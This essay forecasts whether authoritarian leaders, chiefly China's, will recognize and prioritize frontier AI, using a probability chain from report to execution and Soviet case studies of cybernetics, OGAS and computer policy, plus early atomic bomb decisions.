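# Forecasting whether authoritarian leaderships will recognize and prioritize frontier AI

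## What is being forecast

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time, and the work of building it. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and work through a physics problem, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess. The frontier moves, so a model that is on it this winter may be well behind within a year. Definitions also differ. California's Senate Bill 53, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarizes, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, a measure of how much compute (the chips and data centers behind AI models) went into a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by mostly Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. Its definition also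 covers specialized models and the robots that run on them. A Chinese ministry could therefore spend heavily on frontier AI in that sense and buy little that an American analyst would call frontier AI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the further goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organization, prefer to define it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. The choice of definition can greatly change the forecast date. Sarma and Bhatt's team cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while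 their median date for the full automation of labor was 69 years later, in 2116. Forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. A leader who hears "AGI" from an adviser could be hearing about either event. The Chinese official term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is also ambiguous, since it can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

The beliefs of a few officials in Beijing matter abroad because American arguments about AI policy depend on them. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from Americans who worry about AI safety. They say the United States must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so the United States can't. The claim that China won't slow down is about the beliefs and plans of the Chinese leadership, and Thompson notes that the people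 who make this argument tend to begin by saying they are no China experts. The newsletter ChinaTalk found the same unexamined assumption behind American talk of an AI arms race. If the assumption is wrong, the United States is running risks to win a race that the Chinese government has not entered. If it is right, or becomes right next year, export controls, security at the AI companies and any negotiation must be designed for a rival prepared to commit a great deal to the race.

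A leadership that came to see AI as decisive would not necessarily speed up, because it might also be the most afraid of losing control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that on November 20, 2026, President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed to do "joint guardrails" for AI. The value of such an understanding depends on how much each man thinks is at stake.

China's leaders clearly care about AI in general. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology they care about most, but that, unlike Americans, they do not see each new result as a step toward AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials intent on spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. So the forecast has to be about something narrower than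 enthusiasm for AI.

### Recognition, prioritization and execution

Recognition is the leaders' belief that frontier AI could soon be decisive for national power. Prioritization means giving frontier AI money, chips, people and authority that would otherwise go to other goals. Execution succeeds when those resources produce models at or near the frontier.

A ruler may recognize the importance of frontier AI without prioritizing it. The ruler may have a war or a debt crisis to pay for, or may think that officials would only hinder AI companies. Sarma and colleagues note more generally that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because their goals, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

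Prioritization can likewise fail to produce results, because a single national program may be split into dozens of small grants. According to the skeptic in a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, China's AI "megaproject", which followed the 2017 national AI plan, spent about $300 million in roughly that way. The skeptic took this as proof that AGI was never a priority. It is decent evidence, since $300 million is very little for a national priority. But a bureaucracy might also divide the funding for a real priority into scattered grants, and the two cases are hard to tell apart from outside.

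Excellent models and heavy spending also don't prove that a country's leadership has prioritized frontier AI. A company can produce excellent models without any decision at the top. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models startled the industry that winter, was funded entirely by its parent firm when ChinaTalk wrote about it. A government can also have other reasons to fund something that frontier AI needs. The third round of China's state chip fund, at $47 billion, would make sense for ordinary economic or military purposes alone.

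### A chain of four links

For an authoritarian state to end up with a frontier AI program because its leader saw the need for one, four things have to happen in order:

1. An accurate report reaches the leader.
2. The leader believes it.
3. The leader commits resources.
4. The state carries the decision out.

Links one and two together produce recognition, link three is prioritization, and link four is execution. Each has a probability that assumes the earlier links have held. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that an accurate report gets through with probability 0.8, that a leader who receives it believes it with probability 0.5, and that a leader who believes it commits resources with probability 0.6. Then

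0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Although no single step is unlikely, the chance of prioritization is only about one in four. If the state then had an even chance of carrying out the decision, the chance of completing the whole chain would be 12%.

The weakest link, belief, matters most. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the three-link product from 0.24 to 0.288, while the same increase in the third link gives 0.28 and in the first only 0.27. This is because a gain in one link is multiplied by the product of the others, which is largest for the weakest link. The weakest link also limits the answer, which in this example could not exceed 0.5 even with perfect reporting and a leader certain to act on his beliefs. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it on whichever link looks weakest. A detailed study of China's data centers will not help much if the main doubt is whether Xi believes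 what he hears.

Different situations can also produce the same total. A regime in which accurate reports get through only 30 percent of the time, but whose leader nearly always believes and acts on them (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9), also comes out at 0.24. An outsider sees the same inaction in both regimes. A new adviser with direct access to the leader could change the outcome in this one, whereas the leader in the earlier example has already heard the case and remains unmoved.

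Two things raise the estimate. Leaders can come to the belief in other ways, such as through an exaggerated report or by watching a rival government spend, and the chain of steps can be repeated. If each year brought an independent 0.24 chance, the chance of at least one success in three years would be about 0.56. But the years are not independent, because a leader who dismissed the case last year for reasons he still holds will probably dismiss it again. The three-year chance is therefore somewhere between 0.24 and 0.56, depending on how fixed the obstacle is.

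Much of that fixity comes from the leader's technical prior, which is what he already believes about a technology, or technology in general, before new evidence arrives. For example, a report might be five times as likely to appear if frontier AI is decisive as if it isn't. After reading it, a leader who thought there was a 10 percent chance that frontier AI is decisive should raise his estimate to about 36 percent, while one who started at 50 percent should end at about 83 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same report, but only the second is likely to change his budget priorities.

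The first link depends on the reporting chain, meaning the officials, agencies and advisers through whom information reaches the leader. Information filtering, the loss or distortion of information as it moves up, can happen at each handover.

### Who decides in China

In China, the Communist Party makes the decisions and the government carries them out. Xi Jinping leads the party as general secretary. The party's Politburo has about two dozen senior officials, and the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2025) describes its seven-member Standing Committee as the country's top decision-making body. Standing Committee members also run the major parts of the political system, as the 2026 edition explains. For example, Li Qiang, who ranks second in the party, heads the State Council, China's cabinet, as premier.

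The Politburo generally meets once a month to discuss proposals and check progress, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). It also holds study sessions, where an expert lectures and the general secretary sets out the party's line. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts 27 sessions between October 2022, when the current Politburo took office, and the end of July 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The twentieth, in April 2025, was about AI.

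Reports probably seldom if ever reach the leader at a Politburo study session, and he has most likely made up his mind by the time outsiders read about the session. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) describes a two-hour format with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and ten for the chairman's conclusions. A party research office chooses the topic, apparently with the general secretary's final approval, and preparations may take months. Xi reduced the number of scholars who lecture and brought in more officials, and Gore concluded that the sessions were becoming a venue for signaling policy.

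The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party set up in 2023, is a better candidate for the reporting chain on AI. Its chair is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member who trained as an engineer. In *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, Goodrich (2024) pieced together how the commission works from provincial notices and ministry documents. It appears to meet every quarter, and it approves national megaprojects, including one for deep-earth exploration and mining. Its office, inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, receives half-yearly reports from the ministries and circulates reports on scientific developments at home and abroad. Goodrich found almost no public references linking the commission to AI or semiconductors, but he thought it was almost certainly active on both in private.

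The State Council issues the large development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes how offices below the State Council divide the work: the Cyberspace Administration regulates and tests models, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial uses, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The leadership apparently gave the planner this coordinating role after ChatGPT came out, without announcing it. Provinces have science commissions modeled on the central one, and several have their own AI programs.

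The offices that carry out a leadership's decision can greatly reduce its scale. After the Politburo used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. ChinaTalk reports that the projects were to build data centers with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

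### Longer and shorter chains

In other authoritarian regimes, reports and orders pass through fewer offices than in single-party states. In a personalist regime such as Vladimir Putin's Russia, where power rests with one ruler more than with any institution, a trusted friend can take a report directly to the ruler, and one order may be enough to act on it. But if none of the ruler's friends follows AI, no commission has the job of noticing what they miss. In the Gulf monarchies, relatives of the ruler often run both the ministries and the state investment funds, so a leadership that believes AI is important can fund it with little delay. Carrying out its plans is harder because that depends on foreign chips and engineers. In single-party states, reports pass through more offices where they can be distorted, but more people might also catch the mistake.

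China is a single-party state that has been moving toward personal rule. Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* describes the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and above all Xi, as central to major decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, his purge of senior commanders since 2023 has left only one uniformed officer actively serving under him on the commission that controls the armed forces. This combination is a problem for the first two links, because a report still has to pass through many people before it reaches a leader whom few are in a position to contradict.

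### What would count as prioritizing

Nobody outside can observe a leader's beliefs, so a forecast that anyone can score has to be about prioritization. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying such judgments to concrete, observable indicators, and ChinaTalk names the relevant one for China, a radical centralization of resources together with a change of tone. A workable criterion is that, by a date the forecaster names in advance, the central leadership has done at least one of two things:

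- set up a national program specifically for frontier AI, with its own budget and a head who can overrule ministries; or
- ordered chips moved from their existing users to the training of frontier models.

The first test needs a spending minimum, or another $300 million megaproject would pass it. Ten billion dollars a year is arbitrary but defensible, since it is a little over half of what Alibaba alone promised in early 2025 to spend annually on cloud and AI hardware. The second test needs no spending minimum, because taking chips away from someone already shows that another goal was given lower priority.

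Many impressive announcements fail both tests. The Bank of China's 2025 pledge of one trillion yuan over five years fails because it covers robotics, new materials and low-altitude aviation as well as AI. Speeches fail too. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding Xuexiang told a group of foreign executives and academics in October 2026 that AI was a key force in a new technological revolution. He committed nothing, though his opinion is worth knowing because he chairs the commission that could approve a program.

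China already has a system that could organize such a program. IGCC (2025), a report from a University of California research institute, describes a "new whole-of-nation system" that Xi's government uses to mobilize and target resources for strategic technologies. But Beijing has not published its science plan for 2021 to 2035, and it could keep a frontier AI program secret too. A "no" on the chosen date therefore means only that no program was visible, and the scorer should change it if later evidence shows that one had already begun. An order to move chips would be harder to hide, because customers and investors would ask the companies that lost them why.

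## The Soviet record on cybernetics and computing

Soviet leaders faced a similar question about computers between the late 1940s and the 1970s. Historians have since read many of the party and academy archives, so they can compare what the Soviet press printed with what the government was secretly building, which nobody can yet do for China.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field and published its founding book, *Cybernetics*, in 1948. The field's central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. Wiener thought that nervous systems and perhaps whole societies regulate themselves similarly. He and his colleagues also compared the brain to a digital computer. In the Soviet Union the word "cybernetics"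 later came to cover almost anything done with computers, so official attitudes to the field affected computing too.

The Soviet case tests two parts of the chain from report to action. The early 1950s show whether a hostile official doctrine could stop the leadership from backing computers. The years from 1959 to 1970 show whether a proposal that threatened powerful agencies could get past them to the leadership, and what happened when one did.

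### The press campaign and the secret computers

In January 1950 *Time* magazine put an American computer on its cover with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" In May Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, published a mocking reply. The historian Slava Gerovitch tells the story in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). Agapov hadn't read Wiener and apparently knew only what he had seen in that issue of *Time*. Other writers took his article as a signal from the authorities. One of them, the psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, hadn't read Wiener either and borrowed much of his case from Agapov. By then ordinary Soviet libraries had withdrawn Wiener's book, so few readers could have checked these claims against it.

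Critics made contradictory charges against cybernetics, calling it both a pseudoscience and a dangerous weapon and accusing it of straying from Marxist philosophy in two opposite directions. The attacks continued after Stalin's death in March 1953, and in 1954 a standard dictionary of philosophy still called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience".

There is little evidence that the Soviet press campaign against cybernetics reflected Stalin's own judgment of the technology. Benjamin Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, knew of no direct evidence that Stalin took part. He guessed that Stalin disliked cybernetics for the same reasons he disliked other Western "pseudosciences", and concluded that the campaign was far more about opposing America than about cybernetics. One Soviet information theorist remembered the critics as indifferent and even tired.

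In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, the government issued a secret decree ordering two large digital computers. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, traces the decision to the nuclear, missile and missile-defense programs, which all needed enormous amounts of calculation. The mathematician Mikhail Lavrent'ev, an expert on explosions, reportedly wrote to Stalin about the importance of digital computing for defense. The engineer Sergei Lebedev sent the government a report on what a computer could do for nuclear physics, jet propulsion, radar and aviation. At Stalin's request, the decree named the people responsible for each machine.

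Lebedev's first computer, the MESM, was a small pilot machine that he built in Kiev with 12 designers and 15 technicians. Finished in December 1951, it was the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe, meaning that it held its instructions in memory along with its data. Mathematicians from the weapons programs soon came from Moscow to use it. The two large machines followed, and they also did military work. The Ministry of Machine-Building's Strela began nuclear and missile calculations in 1953, and the Academy of Sciences moved its BESM into a new computing center in 1955, where it mostly served the military. The academy's computing institute had 60 employees when it opened in 1948. By April 1952, Lebedev's laboratory there alone had almost 150.

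The engineers protected this work by conceding the philosophical argument to the critics. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information", and editors cut comparisons between machines and brains out of translated books. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh dismissed such comparisons as "totally absurd". They also asked for urgent help, because the United States had 11 large computers running and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union had three under construction. The censors usually let a Western technical book through within two years, but they took ten years to let through Wiener's *Cybernetics*.

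Articles like Agapov's were very weak evidence about the Soviet government's plans for computers. They were likely to appear whether or not it was building them, since Soviet writers were also denouncing genetics, structural linguistics, relativity and a theory of chemical bonding. A foreign analyst who relied on the Soviet press in 1952 could easily have concluded that Moscow was rejecting the computer. A more careful reader might have noticed that the critics did not attack the machines themselves. Gerovitch found that they praised the invention of the computer as a "real scientific and technical achievement" while attacking cybernetic theory.

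### From pseudoscience to party program

In 1952, Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, found Wiener's book in the secret library of the bureau designing the Strela. He decided that cybernetics was a serious science and convinced his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. Together they recruited Sergei Sobolev, whose position as deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy made him hard to attack.

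According to Peters, the editors of *Problems of Philosophy*, a journal that published attacks on cybernetics, agreed to print an article by the three men if the party approved. Party officials replied that the line on cybernetics needed to change, but gradually, and asked for public lectures first. Kitov and Lyapunov lectured through 1953 and 1954, and the article appeared in August 1955. Peters dates the first approach to the editors to 1952. If he is right, the editors were willing to consider a reversal while Stalin was alive.

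Historians disagree about how the authors won the argument. In Gerovitch's account for Nautilus, they did not try to reconcile cybernetics with Marxist philosophy and simply said that it worked. Peters thinks they took more care over doctrine, for instance by presenting Wiener as a critic of capitalism and quoting a passage in which he seemed to endorse materialism. Both historians treat the authors' standing in military research as important.

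Official opinion then turned strongly in favor of cybernetics. In October 1961 the Communist Party adopted a new program that listed it among the sciences needed to build communism, and promised that computers "will be widely applied" in industry, planning and management. Newspapers called them "machines of communism". Gerovitch points out in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that officials remained skeptical of any radical reform of economic management, and that American intelligence analysts mistook the enthusiasts' hopes for government policy. The 1961 program was about as poor a guide to state spending as the 1952 newspapers had been to whether cybernetics was banned.

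### How much the hostile doctrine cost

The delay in weapons work was probably close to zero, because the government had ordered its large machines before the campaign began. In September 1950, four months into the campaign, Lavrent'ev told his staff that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American computing. The campaign was too recent to have caused such a gap. His figure also looks too high, and he may have exaggerated to motivate his new institute. The world's first stored-program computer ran in Manchester in June 1948, three and a half years before the MESM. Doctrine can explain only part of that gap, since war damage, secrecy and a late start also contributed.

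Civilian computing lost more. American companies were using computers for payroll and accounts by the mid-1950s, while according to Gerovitch, the first Soviet attempts to use them for economic planning came at the end of the decade. Some engineers had wanted to start earlier. Nikolai Matiukhin, who had helped build one of the first small Soviet machines, argued in 1954 that a socialist economy had even more use for computers than a capitalist one, but the military put him to work on air defense.

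But doctrine explains only part of that delay. Even with a friendlier doctrine, Soviet economists would have spent most of the 1950s waiting for a machine, because hardly any computer time was available. In 1955 a commission recommended reserving at least a fifth of the academy's computer time for unclassified problems, but its members, all defense researchers, mostly ignored the recommendation. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko recalled that bomb designers used the BESM computer by day and rocket designers used it by night, with "maybe five minutes" left for theoretical astronomy. Secrecy also did harm. Fedor Maiorov wrote the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers entirely from published sources, yet the authorities would allow it only as a classified book.

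Genetics suffered far more. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko denounced the field in a speech that Stalin had personally edited, and Lysenko kept much of his power until Khrushchev fell in 1964. Gerovitch reports two explanations for the different fates of the sciences. The historian Nikolai Krementsov thinks that military value decided them, and that if the Cold War had turned on biological weapons, Stalin might have spared the geneticists and purged the physicists. Alexei Kojevnikov gives more credit to the physicists' skill, or luck, in political games. A simpler difference is that Stalin had taken a side on genetics but, as far as anyone knows, never took one on computers. These cases can't show which factor mattered most, because computing had both a military customer and an uncommitted leader, while genetics had neither. They do suggest that a leader's hostility is a more worrying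 sign for a forecaster than hostile articles are.

### Kitov's letters

In January 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and deputy director of the Defense Ministry's main computing center, wrote to the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He proposed that the country run its economy through a network of computers in place of "manual and personal forms of management". He had already described the idea in a popular brochure, and according to Computer Museum, a Russian history site, he had thousands of computer centers in mind. The leadership did not adopt the network, but Kitov, Shilov and Silantiev (2015), in *Anatoly Kitov*, believe that the letter prompted some decisions on developing and using computers. They may overstate its influence, since co-author Vladimir Kitov is Anatoly's son. Still, the letter seems to have reached people who could act on it.

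That autumn Kitov wrote again, sending a detailed plan, now known as the "Red Book", along with strong criticism of the Defense Ministry for being slow to adopt computers. Gerovitch explains in a talk for the website Serious Science that Kitov wanted to save money by having underground military computer centers process economic data in peacetime. The armed forces had less need of the centers then, but did not want to share them.

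Because of the ministry's response, Kitov lost his post, his party membership and then his army commission. Accounts differ on how the ministry got the letter. Peters writes in CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* that Kitov's superiors intercepted it. In another version, the party leadership sent it to a Defense Ministry commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky. In both versions, the organization Kitov had accused ended up judging the accusation, so the difference matters little for understanding the reporting chain.

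Kitov's first letter asked for something new without blaming anyone, and he came to no harm, but his second letter named those at fault. A leader who receives only letters that avoid blame will hear plenty about opportunities but little about who is wasting them. He also can't know how many other officers decided not to write after hearing what happened to Kitov.

### Glushkov's national network

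Kitov's idea survived because his friend Viktor Glushkov, who had better political skills, took it up in 1962. Glushkov ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev and won the interest of Aleksei Kosygin, then a deputy premier and from 1964 the premier. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, Glushkov was much better than Kitov at keeping bureaucrats on his side, and they gave him many medals.

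His system became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "national automated system". Peters describes three levels in his CIRSD essay:

- a central computer center in Moscow;
- up to 200 regional centers in major cities;
- up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other important workplaces, connected over telephone lines.

A factory would enter its stocks and output at a terminal. The regional center would process the figures and pass on what the planners in Moscow needed, and revised plans would come back the same way. Authorized users could also contact one another directly, without getting Moscow's permission each time. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, until Keldysh, by then president of the academy, advised him to leave that out.

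Glushkov estimated that the project would cost 20 billion rubles over three five-year plans, and warned the leadership that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programs combined. That is about 1.3 billion rubles a year, or a little under 1 percent of the Soviet state budget in 1970, which was a large sum but affordable for a real priority. He predicted a return of 100 billion rubles, but this was a guess by the man selling the project, and nobody had run even a small economy this way. The project also competed with a cheaper reform that relied on prices and profits. Glushkov later said that economists had assured Kosygin in the mid-1960s that this reform would cost only the paper for the decree.

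Three agencies had reasons to resist a network that sent figures straight from factories to planners, because it would have changed their work. The Central Statistical Administration collected the country's economic data, the State Planning Committee turned data into plans, and the Finance Ministry controlled the money. Glushkov finished a draft in 1964, and the statisticians objected to it. The government then had them revise it, and they and the planners spent the next several years disputing who should control a network. TheArticle attributes both agencies' opposition to fear of losing influence.

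The plan revived at the end of the decade, when Soviet leaders learned of the ARPANET, the American research network that later grew into the internet. On October 1, 1970, Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo. An extract from Peters's book in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) places the meeting in Stalin's former Kremlin office. Party leader Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin, the two men who mattered most, were absent. Brezhnev was on his way to celebrations in Azerbaijan, and Kosygin was in Cairo for the funeral of Egypt's president, Nasser. Both had promised to support the plan, according to the New East Digital Archive.

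Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, spoke against the plan. He said he had recently seen computers controlling lights and music on a poultry farm near Minsk to make the hens lay more, and that the country should start with simple uses like that. Peters repeats a rumor that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin in advance that the finance ministry would sabotage the reform if the statisticians ran it. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted that the Politburo might be making a mistake, but thought the full plan was too big a change for the moment.

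The result was a compromise. Yee (2017), in a review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes OGAS as "neither fully rejected nor approved", and Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, calls it partially rejected. Glushkov had asked for a new state committee with authority over the ministries but got a department inside an existing committee. The 1971 party congress endorsed more computer systems for individual factories and ministries but postponed the network that would have connected them.

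Much of what historians know about the discussion comes from memoirs that Glushkov dictated shortly before he died in 1982, and he had a strong motive to blame Garbuzov. Historians are much more certain of the outcome than of what was said.

By 1970 information filtering was no longer the main obstacle. Glushkov had described his plan in person to the premier and then to the Politburo, including its cost and difficulty. Brezhnev and Kosygin may have believed him, but not strongly enough to overrule a finance minister or reschedule a meeting. The leadership had been hearing about the idea for 11 years, though an outsider who saw only that the Soviet Union had no national network might have concluded that nobody had told them.

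### Zelenograd and the decision to copy IBM

Two decisions about hardware went more smoothly. In May 1962 Khrushchev visited a small electronics laboratory in Leningrad run by Philip Staros and Joseph Berg. Staros and Berg were really Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union and fled after the FBI began arresting members of the Rosenberg spy ring in 1950 (Steven Usdin, *Engineering Communism*, 2005). They showed Khrushchev a computer small enough for a desk and a radio that fit in the ear, and proposed a city devoted to microelectronics. In August the leadership ordered a microelectronics center in Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow, and Staros became its deputy head for science.

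Approval for Zelenograd took three months, while OGAS still had no answer after eight years. Khrushchev could hold the product in his hand, whereas Glushkov could show only diagrams and estimates. Zelenograd also took nothing away from an existing agency. Aleksandr Shokin, who ran the electronics industry, had helped to arrange Khrushchev's visit because his own organization would gain a city if it succeeded. Kitov's superiors had also stood between an engineer and the leader, but his proposal went against their interests. Relying on so few people left Staros exposed. He fell out with Shokin and appealed to Khrushchev, but Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, and Staros lost his post a few months later. Zelenograd survived and became the center of Soviet chip-making.

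The decision to copy IBM was more bureaucratic. Soviet ministries had developed several families of computers that couldn't run one another's programs. IBM had announced a solution to the same problem in April 1964 with its System/360, a range of small and large machines that all ran the same software. The Soviet leadership ordered an expansion of computer production in December 1967, and by the end of 1969 industry officials had decided that the country's main line of civilian computers would copy the IBM design. Lebedev objected, as he and others preferred to develop Soviet designs further or work with the British manufacturer ICL.

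The case for copying IBM was reasonable. Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that the United States had led the field since the early 1950s. A compatible machine could also run the many programs that IBM's customers had already written. But copying meant always following IBM, and the first Soviet machines in the new series appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original and two years after it announced the replacement. Some Russian economists still call the decision to copy a strategic mistake.

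By then nobody in the leadership doubted that computers were important. They gave computing a national program and a great deal of money, but used both to follow the West's lead. Gerovitch describes a similar habit under Stalin, when officials distrusted their own scientists and tended to back an idea only once the West had accepted it, although they also suspected that Western publications might be disinformation. Several decisions in this history fit the pattern. Lavrent'ev showed his staff photographs of an American military computer, Staros and Berg were Americans, and OGAS got its Politburo hearing after the ARPANET had become known. A leadership with this habit will recognize a new technology only after a rival has visibly succeeded with it, however good its own scientists' reports are.

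### Why there was no Soviet network

In his 2008 article *InterNyet*, Gerovitch writes that the reformers were relying on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined" (quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, 2020). In his explanation, officials would accept computers that left their authority intact and stall any that threatened it. His book *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* traces the same change in the language of cybernetics, which began the 1960s as a movement for reform and ended the decade as "a shallow fashionable trend", in the words of Penguin Random House's summary.

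In the 1970s Soviet agencies bought plenty of computers but did not connect them, as one would expect if Gerovitch is right. Each ministry built its own incompatible information system, and OGAS had become a patchwork of unconnected factory systems by the 1980s, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. The computers also increased paperwork. Gerovitch reports that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start producing a flat iron.

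Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames unregulated competition among institutions. The Soviet economy was supposed to run on central commands, but ministries fought over budgets and territory with no market or court to settle their disputes. American researchers, meanwhile, built the ARPANET with steady public money and a good deal of cooperation. "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists," he writes in an extract published by e-flux. On this view, a network should succeed when a single institution owns all of it, and the Soviet military did build computer networks for air and missile defense. When civilian economists asked the Defense Ministry to share one in the mid-1960s, it told them that it was getting all the money it asked for and they were getting none, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

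Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the academy and the Ministry of Machine-Building were bitter rivals in the early 1950s and both still produced working computers. The ministry even used secrecy rules to keep the academy from publicizing the BESM. But they were building separate machines, and each could finish without the other's help. A national network needed the rivals to share data and somebody above them to insist on it. Stalin had created a committee for the atomic bomb that could take people and materials from any part of the economy, but OGAS never had a comparable body.

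The third explanation is that the Soviet Union had too few computers for any of this to matter. It had about 5,500 in 1970, against 62,500 in the United States. Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, which was supposed to design the system for managing the whole economy, got its first computer in 1967. The machine was slow and unreliable, and the staff installed it in a local high school because the institute had no building of its own.

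This argument is strong for the early 1960s, since Khrushchev could not have had a working OGAS by 1965 at any price. It is weaker for the 1970s. Terminals are much cheaper than computers, and 200 regional centers with a few machines each would have needed perhaps a tenth of the computers the country already had, although reliable data lines would have been harder to provide. The government also spent heavily in that decade on computerizing management, one ministry at a time. By then, computers were scarce partly because of choices about who should have them.

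Gerovitch and Peters agree about most of the facts, and their explanations overlap, but they disagree about what a determined leader could have done. If rivalry between ministries was the problem, as Peters argues, Brezhnev could have put one person in charge and ordered the ministries to cooperate. If Gerovitch is right, that order would have produced a network, but officials would have used it to collect more reports and demand more signatures. No Soviet leader gave the order, so there is no direct evidence to settle the disagreement. Peters's account explains slightly better why there was no network at all, while Gerovitch's better explains what happened to the computers that agencies did install.

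### How far one country's record goes

All three explanations assume that OGAS was worth building, which isn't obvious. The economist Kenneth Arrow sat on an American panel that studied Soviet cybernetics in the early 1960s. According to Baltic Worlds, he observed that the Soviets were collecting a great mass of economic data that nobody had worked out how to use well. Faster computers would not have stopped factory managers from sending in false figures. The ARPANET succeeded with the much smaller aim of letting research groups share computers. A Furtherfield review of Peters's book calls its central question moot, because the Soviet system had no room for a civilian network in the Western sense. Suslov's caution may have been the right response to a proposal that promised far too much. A forecaster who counts every rejected plan as a failure of recognition will overestimate how often autocrats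 overlook important technologies.

Historians also chose this case knowing how it ended. OGAS attracts attention because the internet later changed the world. Nobody has written a comparable history of the grand technical schemes that Soviet leaders were right to reject, so the rate at which good proposals failed is unknown. The half-dozen decisions described here are not independent trials, because Lebedev, Keldysh, Kitov, Glushkov and the same ministries recur across them.

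A government can invest in a technology its press ridicules, as the Soviet government did in the early 1950s, or fail to invest in one its press praises, as it did in the decade after 1961. Estimating how often either happens would require evidence from many countries and technologies.

One weakness of the comparison with China is that Chinese AI companies depend less on a Politburo decision than Glushkov did. No private investor could have paid for OGAS and no company could have built it, so the project stalled when the Soviet Politburo failed to decide. DeepSeek and Alibaba can train large models while the Chinese Politburo is still deciding, and can show it a working product by the time it does, as Staros and Berg did for Khrushchev.

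## How leaders came to back other strategic technologies

Four decisions on other technologies are documented well enough to compare with the Soviet record on computing: the American and Soviet atomic bomb projects, the Chinese research program known as 863, and China's 2017 plan for AI. Iraq and Libya add cases of failure, since their rulers wanted nuclear weapons for decades and never got them. In each case it helps to ask who told the leader about the technology, how long he took to believe them, what made him commit resources, and what the state then did.

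### One report in Washington and Moscow

By 1939 physicists in several countries knew that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. They suspected that the neutrons released could split more atoms in an explosive chain reaction. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger, which reached him in October 1939. By then, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German army had physicists working on the problem.

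Roosevelt's government responded quickly but did little. A new Uranium Committee met on October 21 and sent him a report dated November 1 that mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility. The committee asked for four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The official American account, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, notes that some of the other recommendations were never carried out.

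British research changed American policy on the atomic bomb in the summer of 1941. A British committee code-named MAUD had concluded that a bomb would need only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and might take two or three years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, a few days after a discouraging report from the National Academy of Sciences. Bush briefed Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. Bush asked for at least $315 million in *Present Status and Future Program* (December 1942).

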